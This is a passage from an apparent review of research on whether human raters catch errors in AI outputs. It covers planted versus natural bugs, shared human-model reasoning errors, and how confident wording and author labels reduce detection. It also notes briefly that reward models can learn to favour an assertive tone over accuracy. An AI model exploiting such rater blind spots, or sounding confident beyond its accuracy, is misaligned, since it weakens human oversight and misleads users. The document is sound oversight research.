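Researchers who plant errors know what is wrong and where, but planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones models make on their own. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, used both kinds. For one set, OpenAI's contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and tried to choose bugs that an AI critic missed at least once in three attempts. The other set contained ChatGPT's own bugs, which a rater had noticed during ordinary work. The inserted bugs were harder to catch and more severe on average.

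The natural bugs were easier to detect partly because a rater had already caught each of them. A collection made this way leaves out every error the first rater missed, and those are the errors that matter most here.

Planted errors can also be too easy to detect. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested an automated system that checks answers drawn from databases. Checks that relied on an AI judge held back 70–90% of planted errors, but the system held back only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced itself. It also held back at least a third of the unaltered correct answers, so even the 70–90% figure overstates what it detected. Human evaluators may not show the same gap between planted and natural errors.

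Inserted errors may be noticeable because they fit poorly with the surrounding text. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model insert contradictions into research papers, then asked people to assess 50 of them. The raters judged that 34% didn't fit the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer could notice such a passage without understanding the contradiction.

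Planting errors may also skew which kinds of error a study includes. A programmer who has to invent a bug will probably choose one that programmers make, and is unlikely to think of the revealing file name that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Experiments with planted errors may therefore contain few strange mistakes to compare with humanlike ones.

### Instructions, rarity and time

Raters in experiments usually know they are looking for mistakes. Dong and colleagues told their experts that the assistant could be wrong and that they should verify its scores, but did not tell them that anyone had altered the scores. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* reports that information given before the task significantly affected how well people detected errors in AI-extracted data. Someone who asks a chatbot for advice at home gets no such briefing and so probably catches fewer errors.

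Experiments also tend to give evaluators material with many errors. About a quarter of the judgements in the EduPanel analysis concerned planted errors, and 59% of the experts' flags were right. If only 2% of scores were wrong and the experts kept the same hit and false alarm rates, 1,000 scores would produce about 9 hits and 98 false alarms, so only about one flag in twelve would be right.

The rates would probably change as well, because people flag less readily when targets are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed experiments in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of images. When it was 10%, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. As the proportion rose, misses fell and false alarms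 increased. Some of this shift is sensible, since a rater who wants to be right as often as possible should demand more evidence before flagging something rare.

Feedback can also shift the threshold. In a field experiment with 290 users of a medical labelling app, Epping and colleagues kept the share of cancerous cells at 20% in the images that needed labels but varied it in the images on which users received feedback. Users missed fewer cancerous cells and raised more false alarms when half of their feedback images showed cancerous cells than when 20% did. The users judged images rather than arguments, but the result suggests that a rater's training examples affect how readily she flags later outputs.

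People may also check less when errors are rare. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) works through a case in which fully checking a financial brief takes 27 minutes and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking everything is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error exceeds 27/600, or 4.5%. The paper tested its predictions on an AI reviewer, which checked more as the stated error rate rose, but not in the way the theory predicted. The paper has no direct evidence about people.

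Time limits affect detection most when outputs are long. Wen and colleagues gave raters three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, or just under 4,000 words. Most adults would need about 15 minutes to read that much, so a rater could miss an error because she never reached the relevant paragraph. But more time doesn't guarantee detection. Contractors in a study by McAleese and colleagues spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review and could run the code, yet AI critics caught many more of the inserted bugs. The researchers attributed this mainly to short reviews, followed by gaps in specialist knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

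### Ground truth when experts disagree

Nobody can check whether a video explains meiosis well by running a program, as they can with code. The EduPanel experts' initial scores agreed at a Krippendorff's α of 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One researcher decided the ground truth after reading the experts' scores, their discussion and the AI's comments. This could favour the AI, so Dong and colleagues repeated the analysis using four rules to set the ground truth from the experts' unaided scores. The AUC stayed at 0.77 or 0.78.

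Expert consensus has a more serious drawback for studying errors that resemble human reasoning, because it can't be used to measure how often people miss errors that the experts share. One video wrongly placed DNA replication, which happens before division begins, in the first stage of meiosis. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct, but the AI flagged it. If the majority view had been the ground truth, the explanation would have counted as correct and the AI's objection as a mistake.

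Dong and colleagues also dropped planted errors when the experts' consensus was unclear or when spotting them required knowledge from outside the video. That made the remaining cases fairer to the raters, but it probably removed some of the misconceptions experts share. The 44% hit rate applies to errors that a careful viewer could have verified.

### What a fair test must hold constant

A fair comparison of human-like and non-human errors has to match their severity. In EduPanel, experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% that were three points off and 55% that were four points off. If the non-human errors in a study were also larger, raters would catch more of them regardless of how human-like they were. Severity is harder to grade in prose than in numerical scores. Teo and colleagues mapped the claims in each paper and treated a contradiction as more severe the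 closer it was to a main claim.

Difficulty is harder to match, because many human-like errors occur on questions that most people get wrong. One solution is to compare different wrong answers to the same question. The coat in the earlier example ends up costing £96. A model could answer £100, as many people would, or £92, which few would. Both answers are £4 out and about the same length, so a difference in hit rates would most likely be due to the kind of mistake.

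The test should also include correct answers that look just as natural. For example, if the price of a £100 coat falls by £20 and then rises by £20, the coat costs £100 again. Researchers need to know how often evaluators wrongly flag such answers as errors. Without this false alarm rate, they can't tell whether evaluators are less sensitive to errors in tempting answers or more lenient towards those answers in general. The syllogism experiments by Evans and colleagues used the same approach.

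To study wording or strategy instead, researchers can keep the conclusion and the error fixed and rewrite the reasoning around them. Wen and colleagues came close to this when they compared a model's answers before and after training, using only questions that both versions got wrong. Their reading questions had two options, so both versions had chosen the same wrong answer and differed only in how they argued for it.

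Such rewritten versions must also be similar in length, particularly when evaluators have a time limit. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that their formats differed in length, wording and detail as well as structure. In the school maths experiment, the researchers kept every solution to between four and seven steps.

Researchers also need to know what each rater believes, since a wrong answer such as £100 may match her own answer or only other people's. Asking for her answer beforehand shows whether it matches, but makes her solve the problem, which may change how she checks the output. Asking a similar group of people instead avoids that effect, but only estimates how likely she is to share the mistake.

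Finally, a study needs many different errors of each kind as well as many raters. EduPanel's 312 judgements of planted errors cover only 26 errors, so replacing an error that nobody caught with one that everybody caught would raise the hit rate by almost four percentage points.

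## Do AI models make the mistakes people make?

Whether raters overlook human-like errors matters only if models make them. Several research groups have compared the mistakes of people and models on short questions with known answers. The participants in these studies didn't check AI output, so the results bear on how often raters will see each kind of error, not how often they will catch it.

### Measuring whether mistakes coincide

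Two people who each get 80% of a test right will fail some of the same questions by luck alone. To allow for this, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, adapted a statistic called Cohen's kappa into a measure of error consistency. It starts with the observed overlap, c_obs, which is the share of questions that both people got right or both got wrong. If their accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected overlap is

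c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency is the excess over this figure, divided by the gap between chance and perfect overlap:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

A κ of 1 means the two fail exactly the same questions, and 0 means their errors coincide no more often than they would by chance. A negative value means each tends to fail where the other succeeds.

Suppose a rater and a model each answer 80 of 100 two-choice questions correctly. The expected overlap is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68, and κ depends on how many of their 20 errors they share:

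| Shared errors | Both right | c_obs | κ | Model errors the rater catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 20 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.68 | 0 | 16 |
| 12 | 72 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 8 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 |

The last column assumes that the rater solves each problem herself and flags every answer that differs from hers. Her accuracy and the model's are the same in every row, yet she may catch all of its errors or none.

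When questions have more than two options, κ doesn't measure whether two observers gave the same wrong answer. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measured a stricter kind of agreement, called misclassification agreement, which is how often two observers choose the same wrong label when both are wrong. A rater who looks for errors by comparing answers will miss these shared errors because the answers match.

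Geirhos and colleagues applied error consistency to image recognition. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the time, sorted the same pictures. On images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, the average κ was 0.33 between pairs of people, but 0.07 between people and ResNet-50, a widely used network. Between ResNet-50 and a network designed to imitate the primate visual system, κ was 0.71. A κ near zero is good evidence that people and networks use different strategies, but a high κ would not prove that they use the same one, because different strategies can fail on the same pictures.

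### Logical fallacies

Language models learn from human writing, so their reasoning mistakes might be closer to ours. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested this with the erotetic theory of reasoning, a formal account of how people draw conclusions. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. Does it follow that Mary has an ace? In earlier research, 60% of people said yes, which is wrong because Sally could have a king even if the second possibility is true. According to the theory, people treat the possibilities as candidate answers to a question, and they drop the second too early because Sally's king matches the first.

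The researchers used a program based on the theory to generate 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacy. They wrote the problems as stories, such as an alchemist's notes on mysterious substances, and asked 38 models what followed, if anything. A wrong answer counted as a human-like fallacy if the theory predicted it, so the label depends on the theory rather than on people's answers to these particular problems.

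Predicted fallacies tended to make up a larger share of the wrong answers from more capable models (ρ = 0.36, p = 0.03). ρ measures how closely two rankings agree, and 0.36 is a fairly loose relationship. The capability scores came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between pairs of answers, so they partly reflect human approval. Ranking 19 of the models by the computing power used to train them gave a higher correlation, 0.49, so approval alone probably doesn't explain the trend.

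The models answered 40.6% of the problems correctly on average, and higher-rated models did no better (ρ = −0.04). Richardson and colleagues also found no significant relationship between a model's rating and the proportion of all problems on which it committed a fallacy. An increase would be expected if the number of errors stayed level while the human-like share rose. Accuracy ranged from 18.6% to 91.7%, and variation that wide could hide a modest increase. The study gives some evidence that the mix of errors changes with capability, but it doesn't show that raters will see more fallacies.

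An earlier study, *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, 2023), tested three models from one developer on classic problems from the psychology of reasoning. The rate of human-like fallacies rose from 18% for GPT-3 to 33% for GPT-3.5 and 34% for GPT-4. The paper suggests that the same patterns of thought produce both good and bad everyday reasoning. If so, a model could learn the fallacies from examples of people reasoning well.

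Another sign that models resemble people is that the order of the premises affects the conclusions both draw, even though it makes no logical difference. When Richardson and colleagues reversed the order, most of the models committed significantly fewer fallacies. GPT-4.5, for example, correctly answered 68% of the problems on which it had previously committed a fallacy.

None of this shows how often today's models commit fallacies. Richardson and colleagues designed every problem to provoke one, and the newest models they tested date from early 2025. They also limited models that reason before answering to 2,400 tokens of reasoning, or roughly 1,800 words.

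### Statistical and clinical judgement

Some human-like errors are common among experts. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real difference between two treatments, and smaller values are stronger evidence of a difference. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. Many then treat 0.05 as the boundary between an effect and no effect, a mistake known as dichotomania. McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for this mistake in *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, using questions McShane and Gal had earlier put to academic researchers.

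In one question, cancer patients in group A lived for an average of 8.2 months after diagnosis and those in group B for 7.5 months. The models had to choose the most accurate summary. The correct summary is that group A lived longer on average, whatever the p-value, because 8.2 is more than 7.5. In another question, 52% of patients recovered on drug A and 44% on drug B, and the models had to say which drug gave a new patient the better chance of recovery.

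Neither answer should change when p moves from 0.049 to 0.051. If nothing else is known about the drugs, the probability that drug A is better is 1 − p/2, which is 97.55% at 0.049 and 97.45% at 0.051. Yet the models almost always chose drug A when p was 0.049 and very seldom when it was 0.051, according to Kellogg Insight's *When AI Thinks Too Much Like a Human* (2025), an article from McShane's business school. When p was 0.049, they also nearly always said that group A had lived longer, but they said so much less often when it was 0.051.

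Including the American Statistical Association's warning against such thresholds in the question didn't help. A newer version of ChatGPT, designed to reason through problems in steps, showed the error more strongly than older ones. McShane and colleagues also describe some interpretations as highly erratic, so not every mistake fitted the human pattern. The models they tested are now well over a year old, and later ones may do better.

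In the earlier studies, researchers in medicine, psychology, economics and other fields had answered in much the same way, and so had statisticians, to a lesser degree. The people best qualified to review an AI-written analysis may therefore share its mistake. McShane and colleagues also describe an older survey in which psychology staff and students judged six false statements about a p-value. Only 6 of the 30 lecturers and professors who taught statistics rejected all six.

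*Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports on a study in which models showed cognitive biases also seen in doctors, often more strongly than practising doctors do. A model with an exaggerated bias could make a human kind of mistake even on cases that most doctors get right. A doctor who worked through such a case herself would probably notice that her answer differed from the model's.

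### Everyday reasoning

People also make consistent mistakes about ordinary situations that need no training in logic or statistics. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave 142 people and 46 models short scenes with two possible completions. In one, the soup is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and the soup gets either warmer or colder. Colder is the better completion because the soup isn't on the stove. The human participants, all crowd workers, chose the better completion 71% of the time.

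Details that should have made no difference affected people and models in similar ways. When asked about coffee, 79% of people correctly said that it would get colder, but fewer than 1% said the same of stew. People and models also did worse when somebody turned around near a painting to the north than when the landmark was a distant city, although turning around moves neither landmark. Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers best fitted the human data, was right only 61% of the time. Its results across the types of scene and question correlated with human accuracy at 0.89.

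Carelessness doesn't explain the human errors. When people in a second group got questions wrong, Studdiford and Lupyan showed them those questions again later in the session. People tended to repeat their mistakes, and some wrote justifications for them. A rater who would defend a wrong answer on a second look seems unlikely to object when a model gives the same answer, though the study didn't test this.

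Stronger models did not follow this pattern. In everyday reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 87%, well above the human participants, and both matched human responses less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often made. This is consistent with the fallacy study's finding that the errors of more capable models were more human-like, because that study measured the share of errors that were human-like, on problems where more capable models were no more accurate.

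If human-like errors are harder to catch, raters will catch a smaller share of a model's errors when more of them are human-like, but they may still miss fewer if the model makes fewer errors overall. Suppose raters catch 40% of human-like errors and 90% of others. If a model makes 30 errors, half of them human-like, raters catch 19.5 on average (65%) and miss 10.5. If a better model makes 10 errors, 8 of them human-like, they catch 5 on average (50%) and miss 5.

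### Mistakes that few people make

The gap that Geirhos and colleagues found in image recognition has not closed. Xu and colleagues compared people with a range of image models on pictures distorted in 65 ways, and grouped the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, made the most human-like errors overall, but no model's errors matched people's nearly as closely as people's errors matched one another's. A model's accuracy was a poor guide to how human-like its errors were. Vision transformers, a newer design than convolutional networks, were often at least as accurate as other models, but they made the least human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures.

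Models resemble people more on the second measure, misclassification agreement. When a model and a person both mislabelled a mildly distorted picture, several models chose the same wrong label as the person almost as often as another person did. Some blurred or noisy pictures seem to suggest the same wrong object to people and models. These were specialised image models, most of them several years old, so the results may not apply to current chatbots.

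Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) sort errors more simply in *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*. They tested a ResNet-50 classifier on 18,500 photographs of cats and dogs from 37 breeds. They counted confusing two breeds of dog as a human-like error and confusing a dog with a cat as a non-human one. Of the classifier's 4,280 errors, 1,843 (43%) were non-human. If it had picked its wrong breeds at random and erred equally often on every breed, about 45% would have been non-human, so by this standard its mistakes were hardly more human-like than random ones. The rule works less well in medicine, where they counted any confusion of benign and malignant skin lesions as non-human but acknowledged that people may make some of these errors too.

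Large multimodal models, which take both text and images, can fail badly at simple visual tasks. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes 17 such tasks, including counting the loops in a tangle. Three people averaged 96.1%, and each scored above 94%. The best of six leading models, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of the 85 problems, and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5% of them. Most of the models' errors were therefore on problems that people can solve, although three people are a small sample.

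*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. One asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and closely related versions of a question, the average fell to 85.8%. The best models therefore now make few non-human errors even on questions of this kind, but one correct answer doesn't show that a model will get the next version right.

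Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less on visual questions than on questions about text or symbols. These figures don't show how common such errors are in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already failed and kept only those on which a failure would look absurd.

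### How the balance depends on the task

People and models are most likely to make the same mistakes on verbal problems with a tempting wrong answer, particularly when education doesn't remove the temptation, as with p-values. Raters who work through such problems themselves will tend to approve the model's errors, and adding more raters with the same training won't help much. In everyday reasoning, the risk of approving shared errors is greater with small, cheap models than with the strongest ones, which now make fewer of these mistakes than the people who might check them.

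In a simple visual task such as counting mugs, by contrast, almost anyone who counts will catch a wrong answer, so a missed error would usually mean that the rater didn't count. A second rater or a reminder to check could then help.

We don't know how often AI models' mistakes resemble people's in long research reports and large code changes. Measuring error consistency requires people and models to attempt the same items, each with a right answer, and a report or a codebase doesn't divide neatly into such items. Bowkis and colleagues predict that AI agents will make alien mistakes in this kind of work, so studies of short questions can't confirm or refute their prediction.

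## Experiments with flaws planted in written reasoning

A rater's judgement of a model's reasoning can depend on whether she already favours the conclusion, finds the tone reassuring or believes that a person wrote the text, as well as on the logic. Researchers have tested these influences by giving people written reasoning or answers and varying such features. Most of the experiments measured whether people noticed errors, but one collected ratings of logical quality and another measured only reliance.

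None of these experiments compared human-like errors with non-human ones. They mainly concern two other kinds of resemblance: a conclusion the reader shares, and human wording or authorship.

### Flaws that readers notice and flaws that they miss

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, asked 800 crowd workers in the United States to judge an AI model's moral reasoning. Each worker saw one picture, a short description of the situation, a chain of thought and a verdict on whether the conduct was acceptable. They then answered three questions in a fixed order: whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They answered the last two on a scale from 1 to 7.

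GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote the original chains of thought. After GPT-5.2 and two human annotators confirmed that these had no flaws, the researchers planted a single flaw in some of them. For example, if a woman takes a coat from a hook in a café and the model calls it theft, an omission would remove the step establishing that the coat isn't hers. A contradiction would call the coat hers in one sentence and somebody else's in another. A hallucination would add a detail that appears in neither the picture nor the description, such as a waiter shouting after her. Two annotators later reviewed 120 of the altered chains and found the intended flaw in 95.8% of them.

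| Chain of thought | Reported as flawed | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

The d′ column measures how well people distinguished each kind of flawed chain from a clean one, using a false alarm rate of 15.5%. Participants were about half as sensitive to omissions as to the other flaws. Omissions also reduced agreement and trust the least. Because each person judged only one chain, the figures describe the group rather than any individual's ability.

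Readers can object to a sentence that contains a contradiction or an invented detail, but an omission has no such sentence, and they may fill the gap without realising it. Everyday arguments rely on people filling such gaps. For example, "Leo can't vote because he's fifteen" leaves out the voting age, and hardly anyone would call that an error. Park and colleagues suggest that some participants also considered the missing steps too obvious to mention. Some of the 60.6% who didn't report an omission may therefore have seen the gap and judged it harmless.

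A reader fills a gap in the reasoning with a step that seems natural to her, so she should be most likely to overlook a missing step that she would have taken herself, even if that step is a mistake. The experiment can't confirm this because the researchers didn't ask participants how they would have reasoned.

AI models had similar difficulty with omissions. Park and colleagues asked six models that interpret images, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same general question about errors. The models caught 30–68% of omissions, compared with 70–94% of contradictions and 50–88% of hallucinations.

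In a separate test, the wording of the question greatly affected how well an AI judge detected omissions. The judge caught 31% of them when the researchers asked only whether there was an error, and 79% when they also defined the three kinds of flaw. It wrongly flagged 20% of clean chains both times, so its d′ rose from 0.35 to 1.65. When told to look for missing premises, it caught 90% of omissions but wrongly flagged 50% of clean chains, and its d′ fell to 1.28. The human participants received only the general question. Definitions might have helped them too, but the study didn't test this.

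These misses matter more if models often leave out necessary steps. To estimate how often they do, Park and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify the explanations that the six models gave for 200 scenarios. Omissions were the most common flaw, appearing in roughly 56–68% of the explanations. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's check on 50 scenarios, in which the judge found flaws of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's explanations.

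Even 23% may be too high, because an AI judge given the same instructions had reported flaws in 20% of clean chains. Two annotators reviewed a sample of the classifications and reported 92% agreement, so omissions may well be common, but how common is unclear from the paper.

### Agreement with the conclusion

Participants who agreed more with the verdict were less likely to report an error (r = −0.29), and so were those who trusted the system more (r = −0.45). Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (r = 0.82). These correlations can't show that people check less carefully when they like the answer, because noticing an error also lowers agreement.

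Suppose 200 people would all rate their agreement with a verdict 4 out of 7, but half happen to notice an invented detail in the reasoning and lower their rating to 3. Detection and agreement would then have a perfect negative correlation, even though initial agreement had no influence on who noticed the detail.

The order of the questions could strengthen this effect. Participants said whether there was an error before they rated the verdict, so someone who had just reported one might rate the verdict lower to be consistent. Combining clean and flawed chains also contributes to the correlation, because the planted flaws made people more likely to report an error and less likely to agree with the verdict.

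Park and colleagues conclude, more narrowly, that people who miss a flaw rely on the reasoning as if it were sound. Among people who saw a flawed chain, those who reported an error gave average ratings of 3.30 for agreement and 1.99 for trust. Those who missed the error gave average ratings of 4.08 and 3.12, close to the ratings for clean chains.

Participants missed the flaw and rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher in 27.5% of omission cases, 14.5% of contradiction cases and 13.0% of hallucination cases. The exact figure for omissions is uncertain because an appendix to the paper gives 42% for right verdicts and 35% for wrong ones, and any average of the two would be at least 35%.

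The design also contains better evidence about the effect of the conclusion. The scenarios came from a benchmark that labels each one acceptable or unacceptable according to the consensus of its annotators. For every scenario, the researchers prepared one chain of thought that reached the benchmark's verdict and one that reached the opposite verdict, and random assignment decided which a participant saw. This changed people's agreement a great deal. For clean chains, the average was 5.86 when the verdict matched the label and 2.54 when it didn't. It also changed how often they reported errors:

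| Chain of thought | Reported as flawed, right verdict | Reported as flawed, wrong verdict | d′, right verdict | d′, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4% | 27% | – | – |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 1.88 | 1.53 |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% | 1.78 | 1.39 |

Participants caught far fewer planted flaws when the verdict was right, but they also raised far fewer false alarms. Their d′, which measures how well they told flawed reasoning from clean reasoning, was no lower and possibly higher. A verdict they disliked seems mainly to have made them more willing to report an error. This resembles the pattern Trippas and colleagues found for belief bias.

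The d′ values for right verdicts are imprecise because they depend on a few false alarms. If the eight groups were equal in size, each had about 100 people, so a false alarm rate of 4% is about four people. If eight people had raised false alarms, d′ would be 0.91 for omissions and 1.53 for contradictions.

The 27% false alarm rate for wrong verdicts may include some participants who were right to report an error in a "clean" chain of thought. Reasoning that starts from true premises and takes only valid steps can't reach a false conclusion. If a verdict was wrong, the reasoning behind it must therefore have contained an error, perhaps giving one consideration too much weight, even if it had none of the three flaws the researchers checked for. Some verdicts labeled wrong may also have been defensible, since people disagree about moral questions and the labels record only a consensus.

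Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a similar effect when people had a different reason to be dissatisfied. They asked crowd workers to check summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for ten kinds of error. Some of the outputs were a model's answers to a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the researchers had told the workers to judge facts regardless of the request. The workers still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these answers. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people's early impression of an answer's quality influences how they judge each kind of error.

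Neither experiment isolates the case where a rater believes a wrong conclusion, which matters most for training. Participants in the moral reasoning study mostly accepted right verdicts and rejected wrong ones, and the researchers didn't record their opinions of the scenarios before showing them the model's reasoning.

### Confident wording

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether an assertive tone hides errors. They gave five models, including Llama 2 13B, hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or authoritatively, as if very knowledgeable. Crowd workers marked whether each output contained a factual error. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers carefully checked a smaller set themselves, though they acknowledge that their labels weren't strictly unbiased.

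Compared with those labels, the crowd workers underestimated the share of outputs with factual errors under every instruction. The gap was 5.3 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16.2 for outputs with no instruction about tone and 22.3 for authoritative ones. It was smaller for outputs in technical language (14.3 points) than for those in simple words (19.8 points).

Each of these gaps equals the share of outputs with a missed error minus the share with a false alarm, so unlike a miss rate, it depends partly on how many errors there were to miss. Suppose raters miss half of all errors whatever the tone, and raise no false alarms. If 10% of cautious outputs and 40% of authoritative ones contain an error, the gaps will be 5 and 20 points. The cautious outputs did contain fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, and Hosking and colleagues note that the cautious outputs tended to be shorter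 and make fewer factual claims.

Tone also seems to have had an effect of its own. The crowd workers reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious outputs. If the workers' hit and false alarm rates had been the same for both, they should have reported fewer errors in the cautious outputs. The cautious tone therefore probably led them to catch a larger share of the real errors, raise more false alarms, or both.

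A second group of crowd workers gave the outputs an overall quality score, the kind of judgement that developers use in training. In an earlier set of outputs, a factual error lowered this score much less than a refusal to answer did. In the experiment on tone, outputs that sounded more assertive tended to score higher (r = 0.68). Hosking and colleagues couldn't tell whether assertive answers were better or only seemed better. Either way, a reward model trained on such scores would learn to score an assertive tone higher.

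Park and colleagues isolated tone more strictly by changing only a few words in each chain of thought, so length hardly differed. The confident versions used words like "definitely" and "without doubt", and the hedged versions used words like "might" and "seems". Participants reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. In their statistical model, confident wording lowered the odds of reporting an error by about 39% relative to neutral wording. Agreement and trust barely changed.

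The paper calls these percentages detection rates, but they seem to include reports of errors in clean chains. They average about 46%, which is close to the 47.6% average for all four kinds of chain and well below the 58.2% average for the flawed ones. So part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms. The effect was strongest for omissions, which suggests that confident wording hid some real flaws. The combined rates can't show whether people became less sensitive to errors or only more reluctant to report them.

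Confident wording can also affect whether people rely on an answer. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose between relying on the answer and looking it up themselves. In every language tested, they relied on confidently worded answers often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong ones. About 15% of the answers that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, gave with strong expressions of certainty were wrong. Participants never saw the rest of the answer, so the experiment did not test whether they would have detected an error in it.

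People seem to interpret a model's phrases by the conventions of human speech, although confident wording isn't distinctively human and many experts hedge. Rathi and colleagues found that the same people were more likely to rely on an answer despite an expression of uncertainty in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese speakers routinely soften their statements, so a hedge gave participants less reason to look up the answer. These conventions can mislead people when a model's wording doesn't reflect how often it is right.

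### The layout of the reasoning

Developers can also change how a model sets out its reasoning. Lim and colleagues compared six formats, all generated by GPT-5. In plain step-by-step text, the model works through the problem. A planned solution states a plan and then carries it out, while a decomposition splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in turn. The other formats were a direct answer, a solution based on a reusable template, and a solution chosen by majority vote from five attempts.

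Fifty students took part. Each received arithmetic problems, factual questions that require several pieces of information, or logic puzzles. One problem tested error detection, and it appeared in all six formats, with a planted error in some of them. At the end, participants chose the format that had helped them most in evaluating AI outputs. Five saw no difference, and the others voted as follows:

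| Format | Votes for most helpful | Flaws noticed | Correct step chosen | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 13 | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 | 5 of 26 |
| Decomposition | 11 | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 | 5 of 24 |
| Plain steps | 11 | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 | 2 of 26 |
| Template | 7 | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 | 4 of 23 |
| Direct answer | 3 | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 | 3 of 24 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 | 13 of 104 |

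People noticed 92–96% of the planted errors in every format, counting "I cannot determine" as noticing. Format mattered more for locating the error. Among those who named a faulty step, nearly everyone named the right one in plain steps and in decompositions, but only 12 of 21 did so in plans. Plain steps also had the lowest false alarm rate, but the difference from plans and decompositions was only three people.

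Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer structured formats but verify reasoning better in plain steps. The evidence is stronger for plans than for decompositions, because people located errors nearly as well in decompositions as in plain steps. The preference for plans was also small, at two more votes than plain steps.

Participants' opinions only partly matched their performance. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 chose decompositions, 10 chose plain steps and 5 chose plans, which roughly fits the results. But 16 said plans made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, while only 4 said this of plain steps.

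The high hit rates are probably due in part to the design. A participant who had already read a sound solution could notice a flawed one because it gave a different figure. In the moral reasoning experiment, where each person saw only one chain of thought and could not compare it with another, hit rates ranged from 39% to 69%. The formats were also tested on different problems, since for the factual questions the researchers planted errors only in decompositions and templates. An error in a plan may be harder to locate because it can appear in both the plan and the solution.

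Plain steps may be the closest of the six formats to how most people would write out a solution. If so, a human-like layout helped participants locate errors rather than hiding them. But Lim and colleagues didn't ask participants how they would have solved the problems, so the experiment doesn't test whether error detection changes when the reasoning matches a participant's own strategy.

### Human and AI author labels

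In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of human authorship more directly by changing only the name of the source. They asked 505 people in the United States to rate the logical accuracy of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained one of eight kinds of fallacy, such as a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. One example was the argument that a long-standing fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal, so people should keep to the tradition.

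The researchers divided participants into five groups of about 100. Four groups read that the author of every comment was a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. The fifth group saw no label. In reality, people had written all the comments with AI assistance. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

| Label | Fallacious comments | Sound comments | Difference |
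|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.77 | 0.42 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.86 | 0.49 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.88 | 1.29 |
| AI | 2.53 | 3.81 | 1.28 |
| No label | 2.40 | 3.87 | 1.47 |

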